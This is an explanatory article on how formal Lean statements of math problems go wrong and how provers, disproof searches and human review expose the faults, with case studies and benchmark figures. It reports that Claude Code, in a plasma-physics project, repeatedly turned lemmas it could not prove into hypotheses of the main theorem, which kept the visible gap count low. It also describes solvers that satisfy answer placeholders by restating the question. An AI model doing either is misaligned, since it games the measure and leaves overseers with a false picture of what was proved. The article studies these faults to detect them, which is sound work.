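Proof assistants had tools for finding counterexamples long before language models could write proofs. Isabelle has two well-known ones. Quickcheck, which Berghofer and Nipkow described in *Random Testing in Isabelle/HOL* (2004), originally evaluated a statement on random values and reported any that made it false. Nitpick, which Blanchette and Nipkow presented in 2010, searches systematically for a small finite counterexample. It translates the problem into a large formula of true-or-false variables and passes it to a program designed to solve such formulas.

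Plausible is a Lean tool similar to Quickcheck. The user writes `plausible` where the proof would go, and the tactic tries random values. If it finds a counterexample, it looks for a simpler one before reporting the result. It should quickly find the counterexample n = 0 to the doubling theorem without its hypothesis.

These tools usually take seconds, so it makes sense to run them before a prover. They have trouble with conditions that a computer cannot evaluate directly. Green's question contains such a condition, because it compares real powers, and Mathlib's real numbers are not built for computation. Rewriting N^0.49 ≤ |A| as N⁴⁹ ≤ |A|¹⁰⁰ avoids the problem, because the new form uses only whole numbers. For a set of two elements at N = 4, the condition becomes 2⁹⁸ ≤ 2¹⁰⁰, which is true. A search through all sets up to N = 4 would then find both counterexamples.

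Random testing also works poorly when the hypotheses are rarely true, because the tool discards every value that doesn't satisfy them and may have almost nothing left to test. If it discards everything, the statement may be vacuous, or the hypotheses may just be hard to satisfy by chance.

### What a strong prover adds

Counterexample finders can only refute statements, so they cannot detect that a statement is too weak. The first version of Problem 728 was true, so no search for a counterexample could have succeeded. It took a proof that works for all positive ε and C to expose the weakness.

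A strong prover can also refute statements that have no small finite counterexample. The glued space that refutes the faulty Poincaré statement has infinitely many points. A prover has to construct it and then prove the properties that make it a counterexample. Random testing cannot practically generate such a space or check those properties.

The draft formal statement of Problem 918 is that a certain graph exists, so refuting it means ruling out every graph on ℵ₂ vertices. The refutation takes only a few lines, but it uses an argument about infinite sets rather than a search.

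A third kind of refutation uses a familiar object but needs a general argument about it. For example, proving that the integers fail the faulty definition of polynomial growth requires showing that no constants C and d work, and there are infinitely many pairs to rule out.

The two approaches also work well together. Moalla and colleagues let the language model in h1 run numerical experiments on small cases while it works on a proof. If the model finds a counterexample, it can then write the disproof.

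### Instructing a prover to attempt disproofs

A prover that only accepts the task "prove this theorem" will never report that the theorem is false. The person running it has to allow disproofs, and the program that checks the result has to accept them. This was one reason Moalla and colleagues chose SafeVerify over Comparator.

To submit a disproof in h1, the model adds `.disproof` to the theorem's name and states the negation of the entire original. The instructions require it to move every parameter and hypothesis inside the negation. If the group in a theorem about all groups stayed outside, for example, the model would have to show that the theorem fails for *every* group, when one counterexample should be enough.

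Lean sorts types into levels called universes, which can also complicate a disproof. A theorem may cover types at every level, but a concrete counterexample, such as one built from the natural numbers, is at the lowest level. The model may therefore have to lift the counterexample to the level the theorem uses.

How a repository states its problems can also help. For a yes-or-no question P, *Formal Conjectures* now states P directly, and a solver can prove either P or its negation. Before accepting a new submission, the maintainers also run AlphaProof on it to catch errors.

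When disproofs are allowed, a language model that has failed to prove a statement may treat it as false and use the rest of its budget trying to refute it. The kernel rejects invalid disproofs, so this doesn't produce false results. But if the statement is true, the effort is wasted, and the model may give up on a proof it could have found.

Moalla and colleagues therefore let the model switch to a disproof only when it has a concrete counterexample that it can construct and check in Lean, or a rigorous proof of the negation. It must not switch because the proof seems long or hard, because the problem is open, or because it vaguely recalls a report that the claim is false. They call the reasoning "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy.

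The same mistake can enter through h1's memory. After each failed submission, a second model call summarizes the attempt, and the next round starts from that summary. If the summary stated as a fact that the theorem is false, the prover might never recheck this in later rounds. The researchers instruct the summarizer to attribute such beliefs to the prover and to note when the checker has not confirmed them. They also instruct it not to pass on a plan to disprove the theorem if the plan rests only on a hunch or on the difficulty of the proof.

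It is hard to tell how much these rules help. On six open Erdős problems, a single attempt with the detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with each attempt limited to $150. But the detailed instructions also explain the tools and urge the model not to give up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules about disproofs.

Rules that suit solving problems may also be too cautious for testing statements. The instructions warn the model that a statement may be false, but the summarizer's instructions say that every theorem "is meant to be proved". A model working under this assumption may spend a long time on a proof before it tries n = 0. h1 still found several faulty statements.

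A tester can avoid the conflict by running the proof and disproof searches separately, as *FaithformBench* does. This removes the need to decide when to switch, and a hard proof cannot use up the budget for the disproof. The drawback is that at least one of the two searches must fail if the statement is consistent with Lean's axioms and the kernel is sound. A small budget for the negation may be enough for a first test, since many of the faults described so far have short disproofs, and the tester can tell the model to try the smallest and most degenerate cases first.

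## What goes wrong when the problem asks for an answer as well as a proof?

The tests so far all start from a complete claim. Many problems are instead questions, such as "find the smallest n with property P" or "determine all x with property P". A prover can't prove a question, so the formalizer has to turn it into a claim, usually without knowing the answer.

### Three ways to write a question in Lean

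Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare three ways of doing this. For the toy problem "find an integer x such that x + 5 = 0", they look like this:

| Method | Lean version | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answer into the theorem | `(-5 : ℤ) + 5 = 0` | Somebody must already know the answer |
| Leave an answer placeholder | `def answer : ℤ := sorry`, then `answer + 5 = 0` | The solver has to edit a definition as well as write a proof |
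| Claim that an answer exists | `∃ x : ℤ, x + 5 = 0` | A proof may not reveal the answer |

The first method is risky for an open problem because somebody has to guess the answer. Language models often do. Hirtz and colleagues had one formalize 300 competition problems, nearly all of which required an answer, without seeing the solutions. When the model wrote each statement in one step and then revised it, 70.9% of the statements contained a guessed answer. Splitting the work into stages and forbidding guesses reduced this to 2.7%. A wrong guess makes the theorem false, and a disproof then refutes only the guess. Of the one-step drafts that an automated judge rejected, 80.6% were false.

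The third method works for the toy problem but not for "find the smallest n with property P". Every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest element, so a prover can prove that a smallest n exists by showing that at least one n has the property, without identifying the smallest.

An answer placeholder avoids both problems, because the formalizer doesn't have to know the answer and the solver has to supply one. But the solver then controls part of the statement, which creates new ways to get an easy proof.

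### Answers that repeat the question

Suppose the question is which natural numbers have property P. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page shows how the repository used to write this:

```
theorem myOpenProblem : {n : ℕ | P n} = answer(sorry) := by
  sorry
```

The solver has to replace the first `sorry` with a set and the second with a proof. As the page warns, one possible answer is `{n : ℕ | P n}`, the set of natural numbers that have property P. The two sides of the equation are then identical, so the tactic `rfl` completes the proof. This works for every P, however hard the question is.

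The same trick works for numbers. One example in *SAGE* asks for the remainder when 2²⁰²⁶ is divided by 1000. The answer is 864, but a solver could also give `2 ^ 2026 % 1000`, which restates the question in Lean's notation. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, another example on the Reservoir page, asks for the smallest number of colours that can colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that it is 5, 6 or 7. A solver could answer "the chromatic number of the unit-distance graph of the plane", which is correct by definition but doesn't show which of the three it is.

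A Lean theorem can't stop a solver from writing `2 ^ 2026 % 1000` instead of 864, even with an added condition on the answer. The two are the same number, and the condition applies to the number however it is written. If one satisfies the condition, so does the other.

A separate program could inspect the notation, for instance by requiring a whole-number answer to consist of digits. Sets are harder. Consider the question of which primes are the sum of two squares. A theorem of Fermat gives the answer: 2 and the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. In Lean, the empty answer and the informative one could be:

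```
{p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ ∃ a b, p = a ^ 2 + b ^ 2}
{p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ (p = 2 ∨ p % 4 = 1)}
```

Both answers describe a set by a property, so a rule against such descriptions would reject Fermat's answer too. His is better because its condition is much easier to check and reveals a pattern, but how much easier an answer has to be is a matter of judgement. Google DeepMind's *FormalConjectures.Util.Answer*, the documentation for the old placeholder, describes filling in an answer as a job for human mathematicians, "not Lean alone". According to the Reservoir page, whether an answer is meaningful is also outside the repository's scope.

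### How general is the "law"?

Hirtz and colleagues call this the Law of Syntactic Trivialization. They claim that a prover can trivially solve any open-ended question whose answer type lets the prover define an object by a property, as Lean's set type does.

The law holds for "determine all x with property P", because the question already specifies which x belong to the answer. It can fail for other questions whose answer is a set. Suppose the problem is to find a non-empty set of odd perfect numbers. The solver can answer "the set of all odd perfect numbers", and Lean will accept this as a definition. But the solver must then prove that the set is non-empty, and nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists.

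"Find the smallest n with property P" is an intermediate case. The solver can repeat the question by answering `sInf {n | P n}`, Mathlib's expression for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers. This avoids the work of identifying the number. But `sInf` of the empty set has the junk value 0, so the solver still has to prove that some n has the property, which may be the hard part.

The law can also lead readers to think that another answer type would be safe. Hirtz and colleagues propose "locks", which require a more concrete answer. For "determine all real x with x² − 4 = 0", the solver must supply a finite list instead of a set and prove that the list contains every root exactly once. They argue that this forces the solver to write down the actual roots, 2 and −2, but note that the lock only applies when there are finitely many solutions.

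In ordinary Lean, this safeguard is weaker. A solver can prove that the equation has finitely many solutions, which means a list of them exists, and then use the axiom `Classical.choice` to give such a list as the answer without finding any of the solutions. This takes more work than repeating the question, but proving that there are finitely many solutions can fall far short of finding them. Faltings proved in 1983 that a large class of equations have only finitely many rational solutions, and mathematicians still have no general method guaranteed to find them all.

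Hirtz and colleagues recognize this problem for one of their locks for yes-or-no questions. They recommend forbidding classical axioms and definitions that Lean marks as `noncomputable`, or checking for them with `#print axioms`. That would be too strict for much of mathematics. Mathlib's real numbers depend on `Classical.choice`, so banning the axiom would reject the legitimate list of 2 and −2. Mathlib also marks the square root function and π as noncomputable, so banning such definitions would rule out √2 as an answer but still allow `2 ^ 2026 % 1000`, which Lean can compute.

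### When the answer changes the question

An answer placeholder inside a theorem can also let the solver choose what the theorem means. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, which doesn't specify whether the numbers are natural or rational. By default, Lean infers the type from both sides of the equation, so the solver's answer can determine it. The solver can make the equation true with `(0 : ℕ)`, because of the rounding described earlier, or with `(1 : ℚ)`.

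The repair is to declare the answer separately and give it a type:

```
def foo.answer : ℚ := sorry

theorem foo : 1 / 2 * 2 = foo.answer := by
  sorry
```

The numbers' type is now fixed as rational before Lean processes the solution, so the only correct value is 1. The solver can no longer change the question by choosing another type, but can still repeat it by writing the answer as `1 / 2 * 2`.

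### From inline placeholders to separate definitions

The first frozen version of the Formal Conjectures benchmark used the inline form, `answer(sorry)`. The maintainers have since moved the main repository to separate definitions. "What is the smallest n such that P(n)?" now looks like this:

```
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
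  sorry
```

Besides fixing the type, the change makes it easier to test provers on solved problems, because a tester can hide the known answer by resetting the definition to `sorry` without changing the theorem.

*Formal Conjectures* gives two reasons for the move. The first is to make external checkers such as Comparator simpler to use. Lean's instructions for Comparator require the solution to contain the same theorem as the original file. Filling in an inline answer changes the theorem, while filling in a separate definition leaves its text unchanged, though the checker must still allow that one definition to change. Morrison's *def-hole minimal example* is a small test case for this, with one gap for a natural number `foo` and another for a proof that `foo = 37`.

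The second reason concerns yes-or-no questions, which used to have the form `P ↔ answer(sorry)`. The solver replaced the placeholder with `True` or `False` and proved that P was equivalent to it. This form could go wrong if the theorem had parameters. Erdős Problem 274 is whether *some* group can be divided into cosets of different sizes. An early formal version took the group as a parameter, so the equivalence had to hold for every group with more than one element. `True` therefore meant that all of these groups have such a division, and `False` meant that none do. The group of numbers 0 to 5 under addition has none, as shown earlier, so once the definition of a division was correct, `True` could not be proved, and if some other group had one, `False` could not be proved either.

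Stating P directly, as the repository now does, avoids this problem and also rules out answering "P" to get `P ↔ P`. This works because a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so it needs no placeholder. Hirtz and colleagues point out that writing the question as "P or not P" would not work, because that is true for every P by the law of excluded middle.

### Green 16 and Open Quantum Problem 13

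Moalla and colleagues found several statements with faulty answer placeholders while auditing the repository's open problems for h1. One was Problem 16 on Ben Green's list, which is about an extremal quantity (the largest or smallest value that something can take) that depends on N. The formal statement had a placeholder for a single natural number, which had to be the answer for every N. No fixed number can equal a quantity that changes with N, so the theorem would be false whatever number the solver chose, for a reason unrelated to the problem itself.

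Declaring the answer in a separate definition would not have prevented this mistake, because a formalizer can still give the definition the wrong type. The answer has to be a function from natural numbers to natural numbers so that it can depend on N, but then the solver can give the extremal function itself as the answer.

Open Quantum Problem 13 had a different defect. It concerns mutually unbiased bases, which are sets of measurement directions in quantum theory. Take two orthonormal bases of a d-dimensional complex space. They are mutually unbiased if |⟨u, v⟩|² = 1/d for every vector u in one and v in the other. In physical terms, if a system is in a state from the first basis, a measurement in the second gives each of the d outcomes with equal probability. In dimension 2, these three bases are mutually unbiased:

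- (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2
- (1, i)/√2 and (1, −i)/√2

In dimension 2, there can't be a fourth mutually unbiased basis, because the maximum in dimension d is never more than d + 1. Dimension 6 is the smallest where the maximum is unknown. It is between 3 and 7, and the usual conjecture is 3. The formal statement of this problem left the number for the solver to fill in, so a solver could have answered "the largest number of mutually unbiased bases" and needed only the standard upper bound to prove that this number exists.

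If the checker accepts disproofs, the solver has an even easier shortcut. It can fill in an absurd answer, such as 0, and prove that the resulting theorem is false. Moalla and colleagues call this uninformative and don't count it, or any other result that depends on choosing a convenient answer, as a solution.

### What the repairs lose

Moalla and colleagues repaired some of these statements by fixing the answer. For Open Quantum Problem 13, the new statement is `IsMaxMUBCount 6 3`, which means that the maximum number of mutually unbiased bases in dimension 6 is 3. This prevents the solver from choosing the number, but it also removes the need to discover it. If the conjecture is true, this makes little difference, since 3 was already the popular guess. If it is false, a disproof would show that there are at least four such bases but might not reveal whether the maximum is 4 or 7. For Green's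 problem, they defined the extremal quantity as a function of N and stated a bound on its growth for large N. This removes the false claim that one number works for every N, but the solver is now given a particular claim about the quantity's size instead of being asked to find the quantity.

Another repair is to require a witness, an object with stated properties. Suppose a problem asks for a good upper bound on some quantity g(N). With a free placeholder, the solver can give g(N) itself as the bound. The formalizer could instead ask for a number c < 1 such that g(N) ≤ N^c for all large N. Restating the question no longer helps, because the solver must prove that such a c exists. However, the solver can stop at the weakest witness that qualifies. A proof with c = 0.999 would settle the formal statement even if the person posing the problem wanted the smallest possible c.

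This repair does not work for some exact-answer problems. Requiring a witness for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem would give "there is a number n equal to the chromatic number of the plane", which is trivial. When a repair would discard the mathematical question, Moalla and colleagues exclude the problem. This keeps empty answers out of the results, but it also means provers get no credit for a real solution.

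One could avoid excluding the Hadwiger–Nelson problem by asking three separate yes-or-no questions, whether the answer is 5, whether it is 6, and whether it is 7. A proof of any one would settle the original problem, and a disproof would eliminate one candidate. This works because earlier mathematicians have narrowed the answer to three numbers. Without such a short list, somebody has to read the proposed answer and decide whether it does more than restate the question.

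## What have deliberate tests of this kind found?

Researchers have found faulty statements among open problems, among the lemmas of a new formalization, and in benchmarks of solved problems. The counts vary widely, and many don't separate the faults a prover exposed from those a person noticed.

### The 291 repairs in Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* gives a breakdown by type of the 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed so far:

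| Level | Type | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | 3.1% |
| | Semantic | 103 | 35.4% |
| | Misrepresentation | 140 | 48.1% |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | 5.2% |
| | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% |

Translation errors account for 252 (87%) of the 291 errors that people have fixed. A reviewer can find most translation errors by comparing the Lean code with the text next to it, but an error in the source may go unnoticed until somebody who knows the older papers reads the statement, as happened with Problem 75. Source errors therefore probably make up a larger share of all errors than they do in the table.

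*Formal Conjectures* does not report how many of the 291 misformalizations a prover found. Reviewers read every contribution, language models compare the Lean code with the source, outside mathematicians report mistakes, and several provers attempt the statements. The remark that inspecting AlphaProof's results "primarily reveals misformalizations" means that its successes usually expose faulty statements, but it doesn't tell us how most errors were found. If AlphaProof had settled 40 open statements and 30 of them were faulty, for example, most of its results would be misformalizations, but they would make up only about a tenth of the 291.

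Dividing 291 by the repository's 7,559 statements gives just under 4%, but this is not an error rate. It leaves out undiscovered errors, and the audit of 100 statements mentioned earlier found at least 14 unfaithful ones. One statement can also need several repairs, as with Problem 128, whose corrections are spread over four separate changes to the repository. More than a third of the statements are test lemmas or basic facts about definitions, and nearly all of these already have proofs, so an error in one is less likely to last.

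A prover can also fail to expose faulty statements. AlphaProof attempted the 100 audited statements ten times on each of two budgets and never produced a disproof, although the audit judged four of the statements unprovable as written.

The maintainers also froze a random sample of 100 open statements for comparing provers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus settled none of them in first runs on modest budgets. AlphaProof runs regularly on the whole repository, so contributors had presumably already repaired many of the statements with an easy proof or disproof, which probably explains the result. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often formalizers make mistakes in a first draft.

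The maintainers have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Thirteen have a formal proof, one follows from a related conjecture, and three already had a solution in the literature, so they were mislabeled as open even though their statements were correct.

AlphaProof Nexus has also had a much larger run, in which its developers applied it to the full repository. The system combines a language model, which sketches proofs and revises them using Lean's error messages, with AlphaProof, which works on the smaller steps. Moalla and colleagues explain that its problem files can mark a conjecture's truth value as editable, so the system can decide whether to prove or refute the conjecture. In this run it resolved several open problems, including nine Erdős problems. *Formal Conjectures* gives no count of faulty statements for the run. The human review of the system's 44 OEIS results, described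 earlier, found no faulty statements.

### h1 on 236 open targets

Moalla and colleagues give more detail about the faults they found. They selected 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open and ran h1 on them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its language model, h1 settled eight:

- three OEIS conjectures
- variants of Erdős Problems 138 and 337
- the existence of a certain quantum state shared by nine parties (Open Quantum Problem 35)
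- Conjectures 100 and 314 from Written on the Wall II, a list of computer-generated conjectures about graphs

h1 proved the last two only after the researchers had corrected their formal statements.

One of the OEIS conjectures shows why faults are rarer in that collection. It is about a sequence that begins 4, 16, 63, 249, 984. A rule involving a square and a division produces each term from the previous two, and the conjecture is that a much simpler rule gives the same numbers:

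a(n) = 4a(n − 1) − a(n − 3) + a(n − 4) for n ≥ 4.

For example, 984 = 4·249 − 16 + 4. Lean rounds division down, which causes errors elsewhere but is what the first rule requires. A formalizer's mistake in either rule would probably have shown up within the first few terms.

The researchers also list the defects they found in the repository's statements. Ten of the faulty targets have names:

| Target | Fault in the formal statement |
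|---|---|
| Erdős 507 | Used signed areas and allowed a triangle to repeat a vertex |
| Erdős 566 and 567 | Counted edges where the problem counts vertices |
| Lam–Litt | Allowed a denominator to be zero at the starting point |
| Written on the Wall II, 100 | Measured the degrees of a graph instead of those of its complement |
| Written on the Wall II, 160 | Did not use the intended indicator of whether the graph is free of 4-cycles |
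| Written on the Wall II, 314 | Used the wrong measure of induced paths |
| Smooth Poincaré, dimension 4 | Lacked the Hausdorff condition |
| Green 16 | Required one number as the answer for every N |
| Open Quantum Problem 13 | Let the solver choose the number to prove |

The list does not include a further group of statements whose placeholders allow an empty answer. Even without that group, the named faulty statements outnumber the eight open problems that h1 settled.

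Moalla and colleagues write that h1 exposed "several" misformalizations through short disproofs, and they give the Poincaré conjecture as an example. Their list of ten comes from an audit of the statements as a whole, and not all ten were found by a prover. Some of the faults would also lead to a proof instead of a disproof.

### Four of the faults in detail

The fault in Conjecture 100 is easy to expose with a small example. Let α be the size of the largest set of vertices in a connected graph G with no edges between them. Let l be the largest such number within the neighbours of any single vertex. The conjecture bounds α by

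(l + ½‖d‖)/2, rounded up,

where ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared degrees in the *complement* of G, the graph that has an edge exactly where G has none. The faulty version used the degrees in G itself.

A path on five vertices is a counterexample to the faulty version. The first, third and fifth vertices have no edges between them, so α = 3, and l = 2. The degrees in the path are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the faulty version has ‖d‖ = √14 ≈ 3.74 and a bound of about 1.94, which rounds up to 2. In the complement the degrees are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3, so ‖d‖ = √30 ≈ 5.48 and the bound is about 2.37, which rounds up to 3, as it should.

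The corrected version is also easy to prove for most values of α. G has α vertices with no edges between them. In the complement, these vertices are all joined to one another, so each has degree at least α − 1 and ‖d‖ is at least √α·(α − 1). If α is 16 or more, ‖d‖ is at least 4(α − 1). Since l is at least 1, the bound before rounding is at least α − ½, which rounds up to at least α. Only graphs with α at most 15 need a further argument. The corrected version was an open problem, probably because few people had tried it.

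Erdős Problem 507 is about how small the smallest triangle must be among n points in a disc. The usual coordinate formula for a triangle's area gives a positive number if the vertices are listed anticlockwise and a negative one if they are listed clockwise. For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) has signed area 1/2, but swapping the last two corners gives −1/2. With signed areas, the minimum is therefore minus the area of the largest triangle. The formal statement needs to use absolute values and also require three distinct points, because a "triangle" that uses the same point twice has area 0. Moalla and colleagues warn that proofs of the original formal statements do not establish the geometric result.

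In Problems 566 and 567, the formalizer used the wrong one of two similar definitions. The Ramsey number of two graphs is the smallest n for which every red and blue colouring of the edges of the complete graph on n vertices contains a red copy of the first or a blue copy of the second. The *size* Ramsey number is the smallest number of edges in any graph, complete or not, whose colourings all contain such a copy. For two triangles, the Ramsey number is 6 and the size Ramsey number is 15, the number of edges in the complete graph on 6 vertices.

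Replacing the Ramsey number with the size Ramsey number makes an upper bound too strong. If a graph with e edges has the Ramsey property, removing its isolated vertices leaves at most 2e vertices. The complete graph on those vertices also has the property, so the Ramsey number is at most twice the size Ramsey number. A small size Ramsey number therefore guarantees a small Ramsey number, but the reverse does not hold.

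The Lam–Litt fault came from clearing a denominator, which means replacing an equation like y = p/q with qy = p. This is reasonable because it avoids Lean's convention that dividing by zero gives 0. But if p and q are both 0, the new equation becomes 0 = 0 and every y satisfies it. The corrected statement requires the denominator to be nonzero at the starting point.

### Lemmas in a plasma physics project

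When people formalize a new theorem, they write many lemmas that nobody has checked before, and a prover can test each one within minutes. Ilin (2026) reports on one such project in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*. The theorem states that, under certain assumptions, a charged plasma in a steady state has zero electric field, a constant magnetic field, and particle velocities that follow the same bell-shaped distribution, called a Maxwellian, everywhere.

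Google DeepMind's Gemini DeepThink produced the informal proof, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the Lean code. Ilin supervised the work for ten days in March 2026 and sent 220 statements to Aristotle:

| Outcome | Submissions | Share | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 111 | 50% | 9 minutes |
| Disproved | 28 | 13% | 29 minutes |
| Returned with gaps | 66 | 30% | 5.6 hours |
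| Failed or never started | 15 | 7% | |

Aristotle settled 139 statements and disproved 28 of them, about one in five. Ilin describes the disproofs as arguably more valuable than the proofs, and the cycle of correcting and resubmitting statements as the project's main way of catching bugs.

Half of the disproofs arrived within half an hour, whereas submissions that came back with gaps typically took hours. It therefore makes sense to submit a lemma before working on anything that depends on it, and to recheck the statement if no answer has come after about an hour. A long wait alone isn't evidence that the lemma is false, since true but difficult lemmas also take a long time.

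Several of the false lemmas lacked the hypothesis that functions are measurable, which roughly means regular enough to integrate. A simple example, not from the project, is the claim that if a function on the interval from 0 to 1 takes only the values 0 and 1 and has integral 0, then it is zero almost everywhere. This is true for measurable functions, but in Mathlib it fails for the function that is 1 on a Vitali set, a set too irregular to have a length, and 0 elsewhere. Mathlib assigns the integral 0 to any function it cannot integrate, so this function satisfies the claim's hypotheses, but it is not zero almost everywhere. The project's disproofs included counterexamples built from Vitali sets.

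Other lemmas were false because of the physics. The theorem assumes that the particle distribution has Schwartz decay in the velocity v, meaning that it falls off faster than any inverse power of |v|. But the matrix that describes collisions between charged particles falls off only like 1/|z|, where z is the difference between two velocities. Averaging the distribution against that matrix generally gives a function that also falls off only like 1/|v|, however quickly the distribution decays, so a lemma that claims Schwartz decay for the average is false. Unlike omitting a measurability hypothesis, this is a mistake a careful mathematician could make on paper.

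The 13% does not measure how often formalizers write false statements in general. Claude Code drafted these lemmas quickly, knowing that Aristotle would test them, and some were corrected versions of earlier submissions. Some of the 66 lemmas that came back with gaps may also have been false.

### What the disproofs did not catch

The project's most persistent problem, which a disproof cannot expose, was that Claude Code often took a lemma it could not prove and added it to the main theorem as a hypothesis. The code still compiled and the number of gaps stayed low, but each added hypothesis weakened the theorem. By 4 March the theorem had 42 hypotheses. Ilin repeatedly told Claude Code to state these facts as lemmas with a `sorry` instead, so that the gaps would stay visible. The final theorem has 12 hypotheses.

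The natural test for this kind of fault is to try proving the theorem without one of its hypotheses. For example, the final version of the theorem no longer assumes a bound on the logarithm of the particle distribution, because that bound follows from the other hypotheses.

The project also includes a formal proof that the 12 hypotheses are consistent, using the Maxwellian with no electric or magnetic field as its example. Trivial examples often make weak tests, but the theorem allows nothing much better here. It implies that every example is a Maxwellian with no electric field, and that only the temperature and the constant magnetic field can vary.

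All of these checks missed one error. The theorem described its functions with `ContDiff ℝ ⊤`, which was supposed to mean that they can be differentiated any number of times. In Mathlib, it means that they are analytic, which is a stricter condition. Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, noticed this soon after Ilin announced the result. He had checked only that line and wondered how many similar errors the rest might contain.

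The search for disproofs could not have found this error, because the theorem was true with the stricter condition. The consistency check could not have found it either, because a Maxwellian is analytic and so meets that condition. A prover might have found it by proving the theorem from a weaker smoothness condition, but somebody would first have had to suspect the stricter one. The corrected theorem requires only three derivatives in velocity and two in space, so it is more general than the one Ilin had intended.

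### Benchmarks with known solutions

Because the problems in these benchmarks have known solutions, even a *failed* proof attempt can be informative if the prover is strong enough.

With GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American undergraduate competition. The two it missed were Problem A5 from 2013 and Problem A6 from 2021. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected some formal statements, including the one for the 2013 problem. Moalla and colleagues then ran h1 eight more times on each of the two problems. It proved the 2013 problem seven times and the 2021 problem once.

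Seven successes out of eight suggest that the old statement of the 2013 problem was unprovable, or at least much harder than intended. The single success on the 2021 problem is what one would expect if the problem is just difficult. The corrections also allowed other provers to reach 672. The reported cost per problem for one of these, Aleph Prover, leaves out attempts made before the fixes.

It is unclear whether failed proof attempts prompted the corrections, but such failures would have been a good reason to check the statements. Suppose errors made 5 of the 672 statements unprovable and a prover could settle 99.5% of the others. It would fail on all 5 faulty statements and about 3 sound ones, so about 60% of its failures would be on faulty statements. On a list of open problems, a failure would be almost no evidence of a faulty statement, because the prover would fail on most of the sound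 ones too.

*MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a less thoroughly tested benchmark. Its prover, also called MechMath, keeps the working parts of a failed proof, replaces the broken parts with `sorry`, and turns each gap into a separate statement to prove. A language model first checks each statement for obvious counterexamples and missing hypotheses, because trying to prove a false one could waste the rest of the run.

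The researchers tested MechMath on 40 number theory problems from ProverBench. It solved 24 and identified 4 as erroneous. If none of those 4 can be proved, MechMath solved 67% of the remaining 36 problems, compared with 60% of all 40. The 10% rate of erroneous problems is very uncertain because the sample is small, and it may not apply to the rest of ProverBench. Ax-Prover's refutation of the puzzle about four primes, described earlier, is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

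People found the best-documented faults in a benchmark by reading it. Ospanov and colleagues found 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, compared with 5 that another team had recently reported fixing. A benchmark can therefore keep such errors for years despite heavy use.

They also measured how much the overly easy statements inflate scores. A translation model turned each problem from English into Lean, and human experts kept only the translations that matched the benchmark's English text. A prover then tried each one, and the researchers compared its proofs with the original competition problems. In one of the better combinations, the Kimina translator with the prover Goedel-V2-7B, these were the results on the benchmark's test half:

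| Version of miniF2F | Problems with an accepted proof | Problems with an accepted proof of the original | Accepted proofs that missed the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% | 37% |
| Corrected | 74.2% | 69.7% | 6% |

The corrections barely changed the prover's raw score, but the share of its proofs that deserved credit rose a lot. Raw scores alone would therefore have understated the effect of the corrections.

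Asking a language model to compare the formal and informal versions did not solve the problem. One automated judge translates the Lean statement back into English and then asks a model whether the two versions are equivalent. It accepted 97.5% of the statements that another translator, Herald, produced for the test half, while human experts accepted 62.7%. For Kimina's translations, the judge accepted 98.4% and the experts 90.6%. The judge was too lenient with both translators, and its acceptance rates for them differed by only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 27.9 for the experts.

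### Which figures can be compared

| What researchers examined | Number | Faults found | What revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Conjectures, all repairs so far | 7,559 statements | 291 | Proofs, disproofs and human or automated review, with no separate counts |
| OEIS conjectures settled by AlphaProof Nexus | 44 statements | 0 | Human review of the results |
| Open targets given to h1 | 236 statements | At least 10 in the accompanying audit | Several short disproofs, and reading |
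| Lemmas in the plasma project | 220 submissions | 28 | Disproofs |
| Main theorem of the plasma project | 1 statement | 1 wrong definition, after many extra hypotheses | Reading |
| PutnamBench | 672 statements | At least 1 | Unclear, but h1 had failed to prove it |
| Part of ProverBench | 40 statements | 4 | Attempts to prove them |
| miniF2F | 488 problems | 16 unprovable, and many too easy | Reading |

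Percentages calculated from these rows would not rank the collections fairly. The 28 faults in the plasma project were in working drafts, which Ilin submitted partly to find such errors. The targets that h1 attempted had already been through human review and, in many cases, earlier attempts by AlphaProof, so one would expect a lower rate there even if the original formalizers had made just as many mistakes.

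The faults counted also differ in kind. A disproof shows that a statement is too strong, so none of the 28 false lemmas was too weak. In miniF2F, most of the damage to scores came from statements that were too easy, which a search for disproofs would have missed. The 291 repairs in Formal Conjectures include both kinds of fault, along with changes of meaning that made a problem neither easier nor harder.

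None of these rows gives the share of existing faults that a prover exposes, which would be the most useful figure. To measure it, experts would need to read every statement in a sample, including those on which the prover found nothing.

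## Which faulty statements do provers fail to expose?

Suppose a formalizer tries to state the twin prime conjecture, that p and p + 2 are both prime for infinitely many p, but types `p + 4` instead of `p + 2`. The result is a different conjecture, which mathematicians also believe but cannot prove. A prover that attempts the formal statement and its negation will therefore almost certainly prove neither, as it would with the correct statement.

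Most of the faults described so far came to light because they created a shortcut. A fault that turns the problem into a similar problem that is equally hard creates no shortcut. A test lemma could still expose this one, since 3 and 5 should form a pair and don't under the faulty version, but somebody has to think of writing that lemma.

### What it means when a prover finds nothing

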